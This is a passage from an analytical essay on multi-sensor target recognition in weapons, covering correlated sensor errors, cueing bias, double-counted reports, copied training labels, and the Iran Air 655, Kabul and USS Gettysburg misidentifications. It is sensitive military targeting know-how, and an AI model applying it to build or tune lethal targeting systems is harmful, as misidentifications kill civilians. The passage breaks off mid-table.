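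SAR images are harder to interpret than photographs, so they need finer resolution. On the scale that Kahler and Blasch reproduce, separating wheeled from tracked vehicles takes a resolution of 0.4 to 0.75 metres in a SAR image, about three times finer than in a photograph. A SAR image that clearly shows a truck as a large wheeled vehicle may still not show what is on its back.

The two sensors can also view the truck from different directions. SAR looks sideways at the ground, while a satellite camera may look almost straight down, so a load hidden from one may be visible to the other. This benefit disappears if both are on one aircraft and view the truck from the same side.

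Different viewpoints make it harder to associate one sensor's detections with another's. The paper on *SOMA-1M*, a dataset of over 1.3 million matched SAR and optical images, notes that hilly ground leaves the two kinds of image misaligned even after software has fitted both to map coordinates (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). On a busy road, this misalignment could pair one truck's radar echo with another truck's optical image. An engineer who separates the sensors to gain diversity must therefore check that the paired detections still come from the same vehicle.

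Pairing infrared with radar has much the same advantages as pairing a camera with SAR, since cloud and thermal crossover blind only the infrared imager. The pair also works at night, which makes it attractive for weapons. However, the same vehicle can mislead both sensors. A heavy truck tends to have both a large engine and a long metal body, so a truck that resembles a launcher in one sensor's data is more likely than average to resemble one in the other's, as the tankers of 1991 did.

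### Imaging with signals

A signals sensor differs most from the others because it classifies transmissions rather than relying on the vehicle's shape, heat or reflections. It can provide evidence even when a tanker and a launcher look alike to every imager, and viewing conditions that make a truck look like a launcher have little effect on its classifications.

The system must still work out which vehicle carries the transmitter. A receiver that measures direction to within 1 degree on either side can place a transmitter 20 kilometres away only within a strip about 700 metres wide. If trucks drive 50 metres apart on a road that crosses the strip, about 14 could be the source. The receiver may correctly recognise a launch crew's radio, but the system may attribute it to a nearby fuel truck. Several receivers, or one that moves, can narrow the area if the transmitter stays on the air long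 enough.

Since fuel trucks and launchers can both be silent, the lack of a signal is weak evidence for either. A system that requires a signal before it reports a launcher will miss every silent one. If it drops the requirement when it detects no signal, it loses the requirement's protection in those cases and relies on the imagers alone.

Published tests of this pairing are scarce. Blasch and colleagues, whose trial included the panel van that disappeared from radar, also combined video with passively received radio signals to classify three vehicles. They used the statistical distribution of the signals and did not try to identify transmitters. Accuracy was 80% to 84% with video alone and 62% or 63% with radio alone. One decision-level method of combining the two achieved 82% to 93%, and another achieved 100% for all three vehicles. A neural network that combined both inputs did worse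 than video alone for two of the three vehicles.

A perfect score on three vehicles in one scenario is little evidence of how the system would perform on vehicles it has not encountered. The fusion formula assumes the two sensors are independent and multiplies their likelihoods, but the published results do not include the number of cases in which both were wrong. The results show that radio signals can add useful information to video and that adding a sensor can also reduce accuracy.

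### What gains in accuracy show

The most relevant recent experiment is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. They mounted three kinds of camera on a drone and collected 3,726 sets of matching images of camouflaged scale models. The models were tanks and missile vehicles, in metal and plastic versions, and a jeep. A spectral camera recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, a polarization camera recorded how surfaces orient reflected light waves, and an infrared camera recorded heat. Each camera had its own recogniser. The system accepted a detection if at least two recognisers found the same class in roughly the same place, or if one recogniser's confidence score was above 0.75.

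Such work usually measures performance by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. The combined system scored 0.827, against 0.772 for the best single camera. Wang and colleagues also give recall, the share of real vehicles found, and precision, the share of detections that are correct. The last two columns below use these figures to estimate how each system would perform in scenes containing 1,000 real vehicles.

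| System | mAP | Vehicles found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 0.731 | 522 | 76 |
| Spectral alone | 0.757 | 586 | 49 |
| Polarization alone | 0.772 | 616 | 56 |
| All three, images stacked for one recogniser | 0.783 | 636 | 55 |
| All three, feature-level method (DEYOLO) | 0.734 | 487 | 16 |
| All three, agreement rule | 0.827 | 704 | 79 |

The system with the best mAP found the most vehicles but also made more false detections than any single camera. DEYOLO, a published feature-level method the team tested for comparison, made by far the fewest false detections, but a buyer who ranked the systems by mAP would put it almost last because it missed more than half the vehicles. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over five classes and because a different confidence threshold would change each system's balance between missed vehicles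 and false detections.

Wang and colleagues describe the three recognisers' results as "largely independent" and unlikely to contain identical false detections, but they do not report how often the recognisers made the same mistake. Some of their examples do show failures with different physical causes. The infrared camera missed a metal tank because bare metal emits little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings, while the spectral camera mistook vegetation for plastic vehicles. But the spectral and polarization cameras both measure reflected light, so both would fail in the dark. The agreement rule would then rely on the infrared camera alone and accept its more confident detections without confirmation from another sensor.

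The dataset also has no class for civilian trucks. The false detections that Wang and colleagues describe came largely from natural backgrounds, and a system that learns to reject bushes may not reject tanker trucks.

Work on optical and SAR images has similar gaps. On *M4-SAR* (2025), a benchmark of paired satellite images, SAR alone did much worse than optical images alone, and every fusion method beat its single-sensor equivalents, the best with an mAP of 61.4%. *Revealing Inter-Channel Modality Discriminability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.3% on part of the same benchmark and 73.95% on another dataset, but it compares only fusion methods, so it does not show how much the second sensor contributed. The objects were bridges, harbours, oil tanks and other large structures in images with 10-metre resolution, where a truck would cover about one pixel. Both papers report average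 performance and do not count coincident errors.

A fusion system can achieve high accuracy without its sensors having observed the same objects. *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (Larrat, 2025) reports 98% accuracy at telling drones from birds, aircraft and helicopters using radar, visible and infrared video, and sound. The data came from two separate collections, and some classes appeared in only some sensors. No single object has a full set of recordings, so coincident errors on one object cannot be counted.

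Older results show why independence cannot be inferred from accuracy. Kahler and Blasch cite a study of ships in which a camera was right 88% of the time, an infrared imager 85%, and the two together 91%. If the sensors' errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. But the three published figures are consistent with any joint error rate from 0 to 9%. The sensors might never have been wrong about the same ship, with the fusion rule sometimes following the wrong one, or they might have been wrong together every time the combined system made an error. The error correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.62.

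They also cite a system that combined infrared at 58% with SAR at 40% and reached 78%. If the two sensors' errors were independent, at least one sensor would have been right only about 75% of the time. Their errors may have overlapped less than they would by chance, or merging features may have let the system recognise targets that neither sensor could recognise alone. Only a record of each sensor's result on each target could show which happened.

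Kahler and Blasch's model predicted 93% for camera, infrared and SAR together, up from 70% for the best single sensor. The model assumes that each sensor detects independently, and the 93% also assumes ideal features and perfect alignment. Its inputs are each sensor's accuracy and image quality, the choice of features and the quality of alignment. It has no term for errors the sensors share, so the predicted gain cannot be evidence that they err independently.

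### Public tests of the StormBreaker bomb

StormBreaker, also called Small Diameter Bomb II, is a 250-pound American glide bomb with a millimetre-wave radar and an infrared imager in its nose. It also has a laser sensor for hitting targets that someone else marks with a laser. US fighters used it against Houthi sites in Yemen in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has published several short reports on it, a rare public record of target classification by a weapon with more than one kind of sensor.

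DOT&E's *SDB II* for the 2017 fiscal year reports that the bomb, using radar and infrared, successfully engaged its targets and correctly classified them as wheeled or tracked in 19 of 22 flight tests. The other three tests "had failures", but DOT&E does not specify whether the classification was wrong or something else broke. With only 22 tests, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 97%.

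More importantly for the truck driver, the bomb could classify every vehicle in this test correctly and still be unable to tell a fuel truck from a mobile missile launcher, because both have wheels. It may be able to make finer distinctions, but DOT&E's public figure does not cover them.

In a later series of 31 drops that ended in 2018, the Air Force added background clutter, simple deception measures and more "decoy or confuser targets" to test the classification feature harder. DOT&E's *SDB II* for the 2018 fiscal year counts 25 successes and 6 failures in that series but gives no separate result for the confusers, and it repeats the figure of 19 out of 22. The bomb also had trouble with stationary targets in some conditions, which would matter for launchers because they stop to fire. Early results after software and procedural changes were promising.

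Operational testing in 2018 and 2019 used 59 weapons, 43 of them in the radar and infrared mode. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, for the 2020 fiscal year, concludes that this mode works well against moving targets "if it receives valid targeting data", but it gives no classification rate and refers to a classified report. Four years later, DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* added two tests, one against a moving land target and one against a stationary one, in which the weapon performed as expected. In another public description of the bomb, DOT&E writes that the seeker locates the target and "identifies (if able)" before guiding the bomb to it, but does not explain what the bomb does if the seeker cannot identify the target.

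These public reports are evidence that a weapon can combine radar and infrared sensors and usually hit a suitable target. But none of them gives separate results for each sensor, so they cannot show whether both sensors would mistake the same truck for a launcher. A buyer with access to the classified results should ask for each sensor's classification on every run, including runs against vehicles the weapon should reject.

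### What the vehicle is for

Even sensors with no shared errors can leave a target's purpose unknown. A camera, an infrared imager and a SAR may all correctly identify a fuel truck, but its shape, heat and radar echo would be the same whether it was supplying a missile unit or a hospital.

Bayes' rule quantifies this limit. Suppose one in five tankers on the road supplies a military unit, so the odds of military use are 1 to 4. If each sensor recognises a tanker 95% of the time, whoever the customer is, the likelihood ratio for military use is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. Agreement among three sensors multiplies the odds by 1 × 1 × 1, so the probability of military use remains 20%. The agreement makes it far more certain that the vehicle is a tanker, but gives no information about who the fuel is for. If the display shows only a high confidence score, an operator could easily take it to mean that the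 vehicle is almost certainly a military target.

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object may qualify as a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A missile launcher usually qualifies by its nature, so recognising its class provides much of the evidence needed. Whether a truck qualifies depends almost entirely on its use. The article also requires that attacking the object offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, which no sensor measures.

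Sensors can provide some evidence of how a truck is used. A camera can capture its markings, repeated images can show it visiting a launch site, and a signals sensor may pick up a military radio in its cab. But each of these observations has innocent explanations. A civilian driver may deliver to a military base once a week and to villages on the other days, or carry a borrowed radio while travelling with an escort. Determining which explanation is correct usually requires information from outside the sensors, such as delivery records or people who know the route.

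Testers who score only the object's class would not detect this kind of mistake. If a system correctly identified a tanker and someone then attacked the tanker on its way to a hospital, the testers would still give all three recognisers full marks.

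## Checking whether one sensor told the others where to look

The calculations so far assume that each sensor finds the truck on its own. In practice, a cue from one sensor often directs the others to it. Cueing saves a lot of time because sensors that see fine detail usually have a narrow view. At 10 kilometres, the camera in the earlier example covers about 390 metres of road, so it needs about 255 looks to search 100 kilometres of road from that distance, but only one if it has an accurate cue. At five seconds per look, the full search takes 21 minutes, and a launcher may have fired and left by then.

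Even sensors with quite different physics may all repeat an error in the cue, so a buyer needs to know what information each sensor had already received when it reported.

### From first report to confirmation

Suppose a signals sensor picks up a radio of a type that launch crews use. It sends out a message with a rough position and an expected class, "launcher". A drone turns its infrared imager to that position and finds a fuel truck, which the imager's recogniser reports as a launcher. A radar aircraft does the same. The operator sees three sensors agreeing that the truck is a launcher.

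The cue first affects which vehicles the other sensors examine. A cueing sensor that responds to long metal objects will mostly send the others to vehicles that already resemble launchers. If half of the trucks it selects are in hard scenes, instead of the tenth assumed earlier, each sensor's error rate on those trucks is 21%, not the 5% that a supplier would measure on ordinary traffic. If the cueing radar also counts as one of the sensors that must agree, repeating its launcher report after the imager confirms it adds no evidence.

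The system may also lower the recogniser's threshold at a cued position, so that it accepts a weaker match. This is reasonable because a launcher is more probable there, so weaker evidence can justify the same conclusion. But a reported match is then weaker evidence of a launcher. Suppose the lower threshold raises the share of launchers recognised from 90% to 97%, and the share of trucks mistaken for launchers from 5% to 15%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 6.5. If the second sensor keeps its normal threshold and the errors stay independent, agreement between the two gives a 54% probability of a launcher instead of 76%, before counting the cue itself. Software that lowers the threshold because of the cue, and then adds the cue to the evidence at full weight, counts the cue twice.

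A cue's label can do more harm than its position. An operator who sees a launcher symbol before the image arrives already has an answer to compare the image with. Software may use the label more directly. It may set its starting probabilities from the cue's class, or compare the image only with a stored launcher pattern, in which case it cannot return "fuel truck".

The system also has to decide which vehicle the cue concerns, and a signals sensor's bearing may fit more than a dozen trucks. Kochanski and Bredland (2001), in *Use of AN/SLQ-32A(V) Electronic Support Data for ASCM Engagement and Situational Awareness*, describe how one US Navy system handled this problem when pairing signals from approaching anti-ship missiles with objects on a ship's radar. The signals sensor measured direction much less precisely than the radar, so several signals could usually match one radar track. Kochanski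 and Bredland warn that using bearing alone can easily produce a false pairing, even with a very accurate receiver.

Their system therefore treated a shared bearing only as a reason to check further. If the signals sensor had identified a missile's radar, the software retrieved that missile's speed, maximum range and flight profile from a library and compared them with the radar track. In their example, the signals sensor picks up what appears to be an Exocet missile on the same bearing as an aircraft approaching at 250 knots. The aircraft is too slow to be an Exocet, so the software does not confirm the pairing. If several pairings passed the tests, the software marked them as ambiguous.

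These tests are much better than bearing alone, but they would help less with a fast jet whose speed and height resembled a missile's. They also use the radar's measurements to decide which object fits the signals sensor's label, so a designer should not count those measurements again as confirmation. Kochanski and Bredland call the false-pairing rate low but do not publish it. They chose the permitted difference in bearing to maximise the chance of destroying a missile, and the main harm they weighed against a wider limit was launching an interceptor in the wrong guidance mode. That setting may not be right for preventing an airliner from being labelled a missile.

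Finally, one observation can return by a second route and look like a new one, a problem that engineers sometimes call data incest. The drone reports a launcher to a command post, which passes the report to the radar aircraft as intelligence, and the radar crew includes it in its own report. If the fusion software counts the drone's likelihood ratio of 18 twice, it multiplies 18 by 18 to get 324 and displays a 76% probability of a launcher. Only one recogniser has classified the truck, so the right figure is 15%. Counting the report a third time would raise the displayed figure to 98%. Some fusion formulas limit this error when nobody knows how the reports are related, but they cannot make up for the lack of a second independent observation.

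### How wrong cues limit the value of agreement

Suppose that on 1% of truck encounters a wrong cue makes both sensors report a launcher, and that on the other 99% they err independently at the usual 5%. The probability that both report a truck as a launcher is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² = 0.0125

Both sensors mistake a truck for a launcher about 1.25% of the time instead of 0.25%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.16. With 100 trucks for every launcher, the probability that a target is a launcher when both sensors identify it as one falls from 76% to about 39%. Each sensor's error rate rises only from 5% to just under 6%, so a buyer who tested the sensors one at a time would see little wrong.

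The table shows what happens if the supplier then improves the hardware. There are again 100 launchers and 10,000 trucks, and all the sensors must agree.

| System | Launchers reported | Trucks reported | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, no wrong cues | 81 | 25 | 76% |
| Two sensors, wrong cues on 1% of trucks | 81 | 125 | 39% |
| The same, with each sensor's own error rate cut from 5% to 1% | 81 | 101 | 45% |
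| Three sensors, all following the wrong cues | 73 | 101 | 42% |

With wrong cues, adding the third sensor raises the probability that an agreed launcher identification is correct only from 39% to 42%, and misses eight more launchers. Without those cues, the probability would have risen to 98%. Better sensors cannot bring joint false identification below 1%, because the wrong cues would still lead them to identify those trucks as launchers. Even if the sensors recognised every launcher and made no other errors, they would identify 100 launchers and 100 trucks as launchers, so their agreement would be right half the time.

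The 1% is invented, and the real share will depend on where the cues come from. If it were 0.1%, agreement between the sensors would be right about 70% of the time. Testers who pointed each sensor at each vehicle by hand would correctly measure 0.25%, but they would not detect the difference however many trucks they used, because their trial leaves out the cue.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked objects by radar and combined the tracks with other information on shared displays. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who concluded that the Aegis sensor data were accurate. The crew had attached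 wrong information to those data.

Part of the evidence came from identification friend or foe (IFF), an exchange of coded radio signals that aircraft use to show they are friendly. The airliner was sending IFF replies in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But an operator on the Vincennes also picked up a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

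The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The operator had set the equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. This setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and according to the Chairman's review, the equipment may have detected another aircraft's reply. If so, the crew made an association error by attributing a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft.

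One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, a sailor had looked for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved a change of time zone. Finding it would have given the crew evidence from outside the ship's sensors.

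A crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might during an attack. The recorded data showed it climbing steadily, as the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* recounts. Three others supported the crew member's report, but the Chairman's review notes that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If the three agreed because they had heard the first report, all four together provide roughly as much evidence as one. The investigators could not reconcile the reports with the data, so they did not establish that the F-14 label caused the misreading.

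The Chairman also did not accept that the F-14 label was decisive. The crew had designated the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and the Chairman thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way without the F-14 label. The aircraft was heading towards the ship, did not answer warnings, and had taken off while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats. The captain had less than five minutes to decide. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the whole disaster on one wrong IFF reply. However, the crew assumed the aircraft was hostile before any sensor had identified it, so on this account the cue was that earlier designation.

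According to the Iran Chamber Society's account, the crew of the Sides, a nearby American frigate, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. This shows that a crew could reach the right answer at the time. Comparing the two crews is a poor test of the label's effect, because they also differed in workload and in what each thought it was facing.

### The Kabul drone strike

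American forces watched a white car in Kabul for hours on 29 August 2021, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had only minutes, but the forces in Kabul still interpreted what they saw to fit what they had been told.

In a briefing transcribed by CNN (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander responsible, said that in the 36 hours before the strike, US leaders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of it matched drone surveillance of the city and some of it conflicted. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla. The forces' strongest lead was a compound, and they sent as many as six drones to watch it on the morning of the strike.

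They then followed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as he drove a white Corolla around Kabul. The strike killed him and nine other civilians. Officials at first insisted that he had visited an Islamic State safe house. The New York Times found that the building was his boss's home, where he had picked up a laptop, and that he had loaded canisters of water into the car to take home. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law but judged the interpretation of the intelligence flawed. Said also acknowledged that confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting an existing belief, was an important factor.

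A white Corolla was weak evidence. If one car in twenty fitted the description (an invented figure), seeing one could raise the odds of a bomb at most twentyfold. If one car in 100,000 carried a bomb, the odds would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The analysts then had hours of video in which to notice other things that fitted an attack. If they expected one, they could count each stop or container as another sign of it, although an ordinary working day would include the same things.

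The extra drones did little to correct this. Six cameras may keep a car in view when a building blocks one of them, but they all see the same man load the same containers. The number of intelligence reports is also a poor measure of independent evidence. The public account does not say how many original observations were behind the 60 pieces of intelligence, and Said's full review remains classified, so the public cannot tell whether the reports about the white Corolla came from many informants or from one whose report had circulated.

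### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile brought down a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and another narrowly missed the second jet. Yemen's Houthi forces had been attacking the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the fighters for anti-ship missiles.

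The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several problems that arose at once. The crew was changing shifts, a helicopter landing had reduced radar coverage, the cruiser's IFF system had malfunctioned, and an aircraft that should have watched the area had radar trouble. The fighters appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".

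The crew relied on their expectations to fill that gap. Air Force Times reports that they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working, but both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 is a data link that aircraft and ships use to exchange information, including their positions and identities. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the operators who had just come on duty did not know about the IFF fault.

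Their mistake about the equipment changed how they interpreted the lack of an IFF reply. Suppose a working IFF system registers a reply from 99% of friendly jets and never from a missile. Silence is then 100 times as probable for a missile as for a friendly jet. If the equipment fails to register replies half the time, silence is only about twice as probable for a missile. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will treat very weak evidence as nearly conclusive, and may make the same mistake when Link 16 is also silent.

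The crew had evidence that the jets were friendly. The Washington Times quotes the Navy's finding of "multiple data points" to this effect. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a stronger finding, that people across the group of ships had the information and time to prevent the shot. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members either did not hear or ignored calls to cease fire. The investigators blamed the captain's decision most heavily, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up firmly. More sensors would not have solved that problem. A system needs a rule that lets a contradictory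 report stop an engagement, as well as a rule for when agreement permits one.

A more specific account had appeared months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. In it, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote that a Gettysburg operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions. According to Eyer, the operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's computer system. He wrote that IFF replies and Link 16 position reports had got stuck in the same part of the system.

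If that is right, three physically different sources of evidence failed because they all passed through one piece of software. But neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts of the investigation cited here mention the operator. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* notes that the Navy redacted this report more heavily than the other three it released that day. Eyer relied on people who knew parts of the story, so the claim about the operator remains unconfirmed. The broader point about software has better support, since TWZ quotes a Navy official who told reporters that the problem with connecting IFF to other systems affected ships across the fleet.

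### From incidents to automatic systems

These investigations show that the mechanisms occur. A crew attached an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft, analysts interpreted video in light of a description, and operators took silence from faulty equipment as a sign of a missile. But the investigations can't be used to estimate the 1% in the calculation, or any other rate, because inquiries follow disasters. Few people investigate the occasions when a second sensor corrected a wrong cue or a correct cue led quickly to a real target, and calculating a rate would require a count of those too.

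The three cases also cannot show what an automatic system would have done, because people interpreted the evidence in all of them. Software with the Vincennes's accurate altitude data would probably not have reported a climbing aircraft as descending. But it might have accepted the stray IFF reply, and no officer would have been there to suggest that the aircraft was an airliner. Which of these differences matters more depends on how engineers wrote the association rules.

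Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American jets in March, but this recent case does not yet provide a mechanism. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced an investigation, and in December Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) mentioned the loss without giving a cause.

### Checks and their cost

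A buyer can begin with the system's records, which should include, for every report, the time, the sensor's measurements, the threshold in force, and any position or class that the recogniser or operator had already received. Otherwise, a later reviewer cannot tell whether two sensors each found a launcher independently or one found it and influenced the other's report. Recording what software received takes little storage. Recording what an operator knew is harder, because the operator may have heard the label from across the room.

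The most useful change is to let at least one sensor classify the vehicle without the cue's label. This requires no new sensor, and the sensor can still receive the position, so the system keeps most of the time that cueing saves. In the running example, suppose the 1% of wrong cues mislead only through the label. One sensor still follows them, but the other now errs on those trucks at its usual 5%. Joint false identification falls from 1.25% to about 0.30%, and the probability that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 39% to 73%. If wrong cues tend to occur in hard scenes, where the second sensor errs 41% of the time, the probability rises to about 55%, which is still a large gain.

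A sensor that is not given the label will miss more launchers, because it cannot use the lower threshold. With the invented threshold figures, it would miss 10 in 100 instead of 3. Running the recogniser without the label should take little extra time if the computer has capacity to spare, but a second human analyst takes longer. In Kabul, somebody who had not heard about the Corolla would have had hours to watch the video and describe what the driver was doing. The captain of the Vincennes did not have that time, so a ship in that position would need a separate classification already running when the alarm came.

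The fusion step can still use the cue when the label is withheld from the other sensors, counting it once as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the signals sensor cues on half of all launchers and 1% of trucks, a ratio of 50. The cue alone raises the probability of a launcher from about 1% to 33%. If two other sensors then report a launcher without knowing the label, and their errors are independent even among the cued trucks, the probability rises to 99%. If both would have reported a launcher whatever the vehicle was, it stays at 33%. The display could show 99% in either case, so testers should measure how much the label influences the sensors' reports. They can run the same recordings of fuel trucks with and without the label "launcher" and compare the errors. If human operators interpret the recordings, different people should see each version.

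Association, the matching of signals to vehicles, needs its own test. Testers can put known transmitters on some of the vehicles in a convoy, vary the spacing, and count how often the system picks the right vehicle, picks a wrong one, or marks the pairing as ambiguous. They should use traffic as dense as the system will meet, since a lone truck on an empty road is almost impossible to mismatch. Stricter pairing rules will leave more signals unmatched, including some from real launchers. Labels should also expire, as they do in the Navy system that Kochanski and Bredland describe, which marks a missile identification as old once it has lasted longer than a real missile could plausibly fly.

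To prevent double counting, every original observation needs an identifier that stays with it through each relay and summary. The fusion software can then discard repeats, and an operator can see when several messages came from one drone. This is straightforward within one network but difficult when allies use different systems, or when an officer turns a sensor report into a spoken warning or a line in an intelligence summary. If nobody can trace a report to its source, the cautious choice is to use it only to direct a sensor, not as confirmation.

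With all these checks, the sensors still look where the cue sent them. To remove that dependence as well, a sensor has to search without a cue, which in the example takes 21 minutes for 100 kilometres of road, compared with five seconds for a single look. A force could spare the time for some of its drones, or during trials, but rarely for every vehicle. An uncued search would also find some launchers that the cueing sensor never reported, including those whose crews keep radio silence.

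## Tracing the labels on which each recogniser was trained

A sensor that finds a truck without any cue can still repeat another sensor's mistake if both recognisers learned the mistake in training. A recogniser learns from labels, the answers attached to its training images, which in design diversity terms serve as its specification. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same specification, so an error in it could have entered every program and the reference program used to judge them. A wrong label can spread in the same way if the builders of a dataset copy it from one sensor's images to another's. Builders often copy labels because people find many radar and infrared images too hard to label directly.

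### Why radar and infrared images are hard to label

An aircraft in a SAR image can appear as scattered bright points with no clear outline. *MTSGL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an expert interprets one. Reflections from edges suggest the shape of the wings, the distance between the front and rear points gives the length, and strong echoes from cavities show where the engines are. Ships in satellite radar images give an interpreter even less information. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used images with a resolution of about 20 metres, in which a small vessel is a few bright pixels and can look like a rock or an offshore platform. According to the paper, it is difficult, if not impossible, to judge by eye how long such a vessel is or whether it is a fishing boat.

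Infrared images are easier to label, especially at night, but they lack colour and surface detail. *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) warns that rectangular objects can look like vehicles in infrared, and that ghost shapes can appear where there is no vehicle. Its DroneVehicle dataset contains 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared images, with separate labels for each sensor. The infrared images have 17% more labelled trucks and 28% more labelled freight vehicles than the visible ones, largely because darkness hides vehicles from the visible-light camera. *MO R-CNN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sets of labels also give some vehicles different classes.

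Labelling each sensor's data separately costs twice as much and produces contradictions that somebody must resolve, so most builders of paired datasets take the labels from one source.

### Where the labels come from

Labels for radar images often come from optical images. *M4-SAR* labelled 5% of its cloud-free optical images by hand and trained a detector on them. The detector proposed labels for another 5%, and people corrected these and retrained the detector, repeating the process until the whole dataset was labelled. Software then copied the labels onto the matching radar images. *M4-SAR* also replaced the cloud-free optical images with cloudy ones, so some of the optical images have labels that nobody could have worked out from the images themselves. The radar and optical images were taken up to ten days apart, so *M4-SAR* covers only fixed objects, such as bridges and oil tanks.

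He and colleagues labelled the aircraft in their radar data using corresponding optical images and expert knowledge. They also drew an outline of each aircraft type from optical images and fitted it over the radar echoes by hand, so even the shapes the radar network learned came from a camera. Wang, Jin and colleagues note that two other datasets use one set of labels for both sensors: VEDAI, which pairs visible and infrared images, and OGSOD, which pairs optical images with SAR.

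Labels can also be copied from infrared images to photographs. In *LLVIP*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used photographs of dark streets in which people could hardly see the pedestrians, so they labelled the pedestrians in infrared and copied the labels to 15,488 matching photographs.

Radar datasets of ships often use the identities that ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Paolo and colleagues matched AIS messages to radar detections, then took each vessel's type from official registries and from a neural network that infers it from the vessel's movements. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) similarly matched 2,014 ships to AIS messages and looked up more detailed classes in public ship databases. For a small test set, *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) assigned AIS messages to candidate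 ships according to the gap in distance and time. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider wrong labels a significant problem in datasets built from ship tracking.

Training on AIS labels weakens one of the most attractive pairings of sensors, a radar recogniser with an AIS receiver. The two measure quite different things, but a recogniser trained on those labels may reproduce what ships commonly broadcast. One ship that broadcasts a false class will make little difference, but if a whole class of ships routinely declares itself as something else, the recogniser could learn to assign the same false label.

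Other labels come from a model's output. *Privacy-Preserving Person Detection Using Low-Resolution Infrared Cameras* (2022) describes a detector that labelled most of a set of visible images, and researchers transferred its labels to the paired infrared images. *OpenEarthMap-SAR* (2025), a radar dataset for mapping land cover, combines some hand-made labels with others generated entirely by software. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) explores using software to convert visible images into artificial infrared ones for vehicle detection. The infrared recogniser's training images and labels could then both come from the visible camera. A visible image does not record how hot an engine is, so the software can only estimate it.

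### Following one wrong label

Suppose an analyst labelling optical images of the desert road mistakes one kind of tanker, which has a long pipe along its back, for a launcher. A detector trained on these labels proposes the label "launcher" for more of these tankers. A reviewer sees the same pipe in the same kind of photograph and approves. Software then copies the labels onto the matching radar and infrared images. The radar recogniser learns to classify the tanker as a launcher from its echo, and the infrared recogniser learns to do the same from its heat pattern.

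The builders tested the recognisers on images kept out of training, but the same analyst and detector had labelled those images too. The test therefore scores both recognisers as correct when they report the tanker as a launcher, and would penalise one that correctly called it a truck.

Say that 2% of civilian trucks are of this kind and that both recognisers always report them as launchers. On the other 98%, they err independently at the usual 5%. The true rate of joint false identification is then

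0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² = 0.0224

or about 2.2%. The table compares the true results with those the test would give for 100 launchers and 10,000 trucks.

| | True class | Test set's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 300 |
| Trucks | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Launchers that both sensors report | 81 | 281 |
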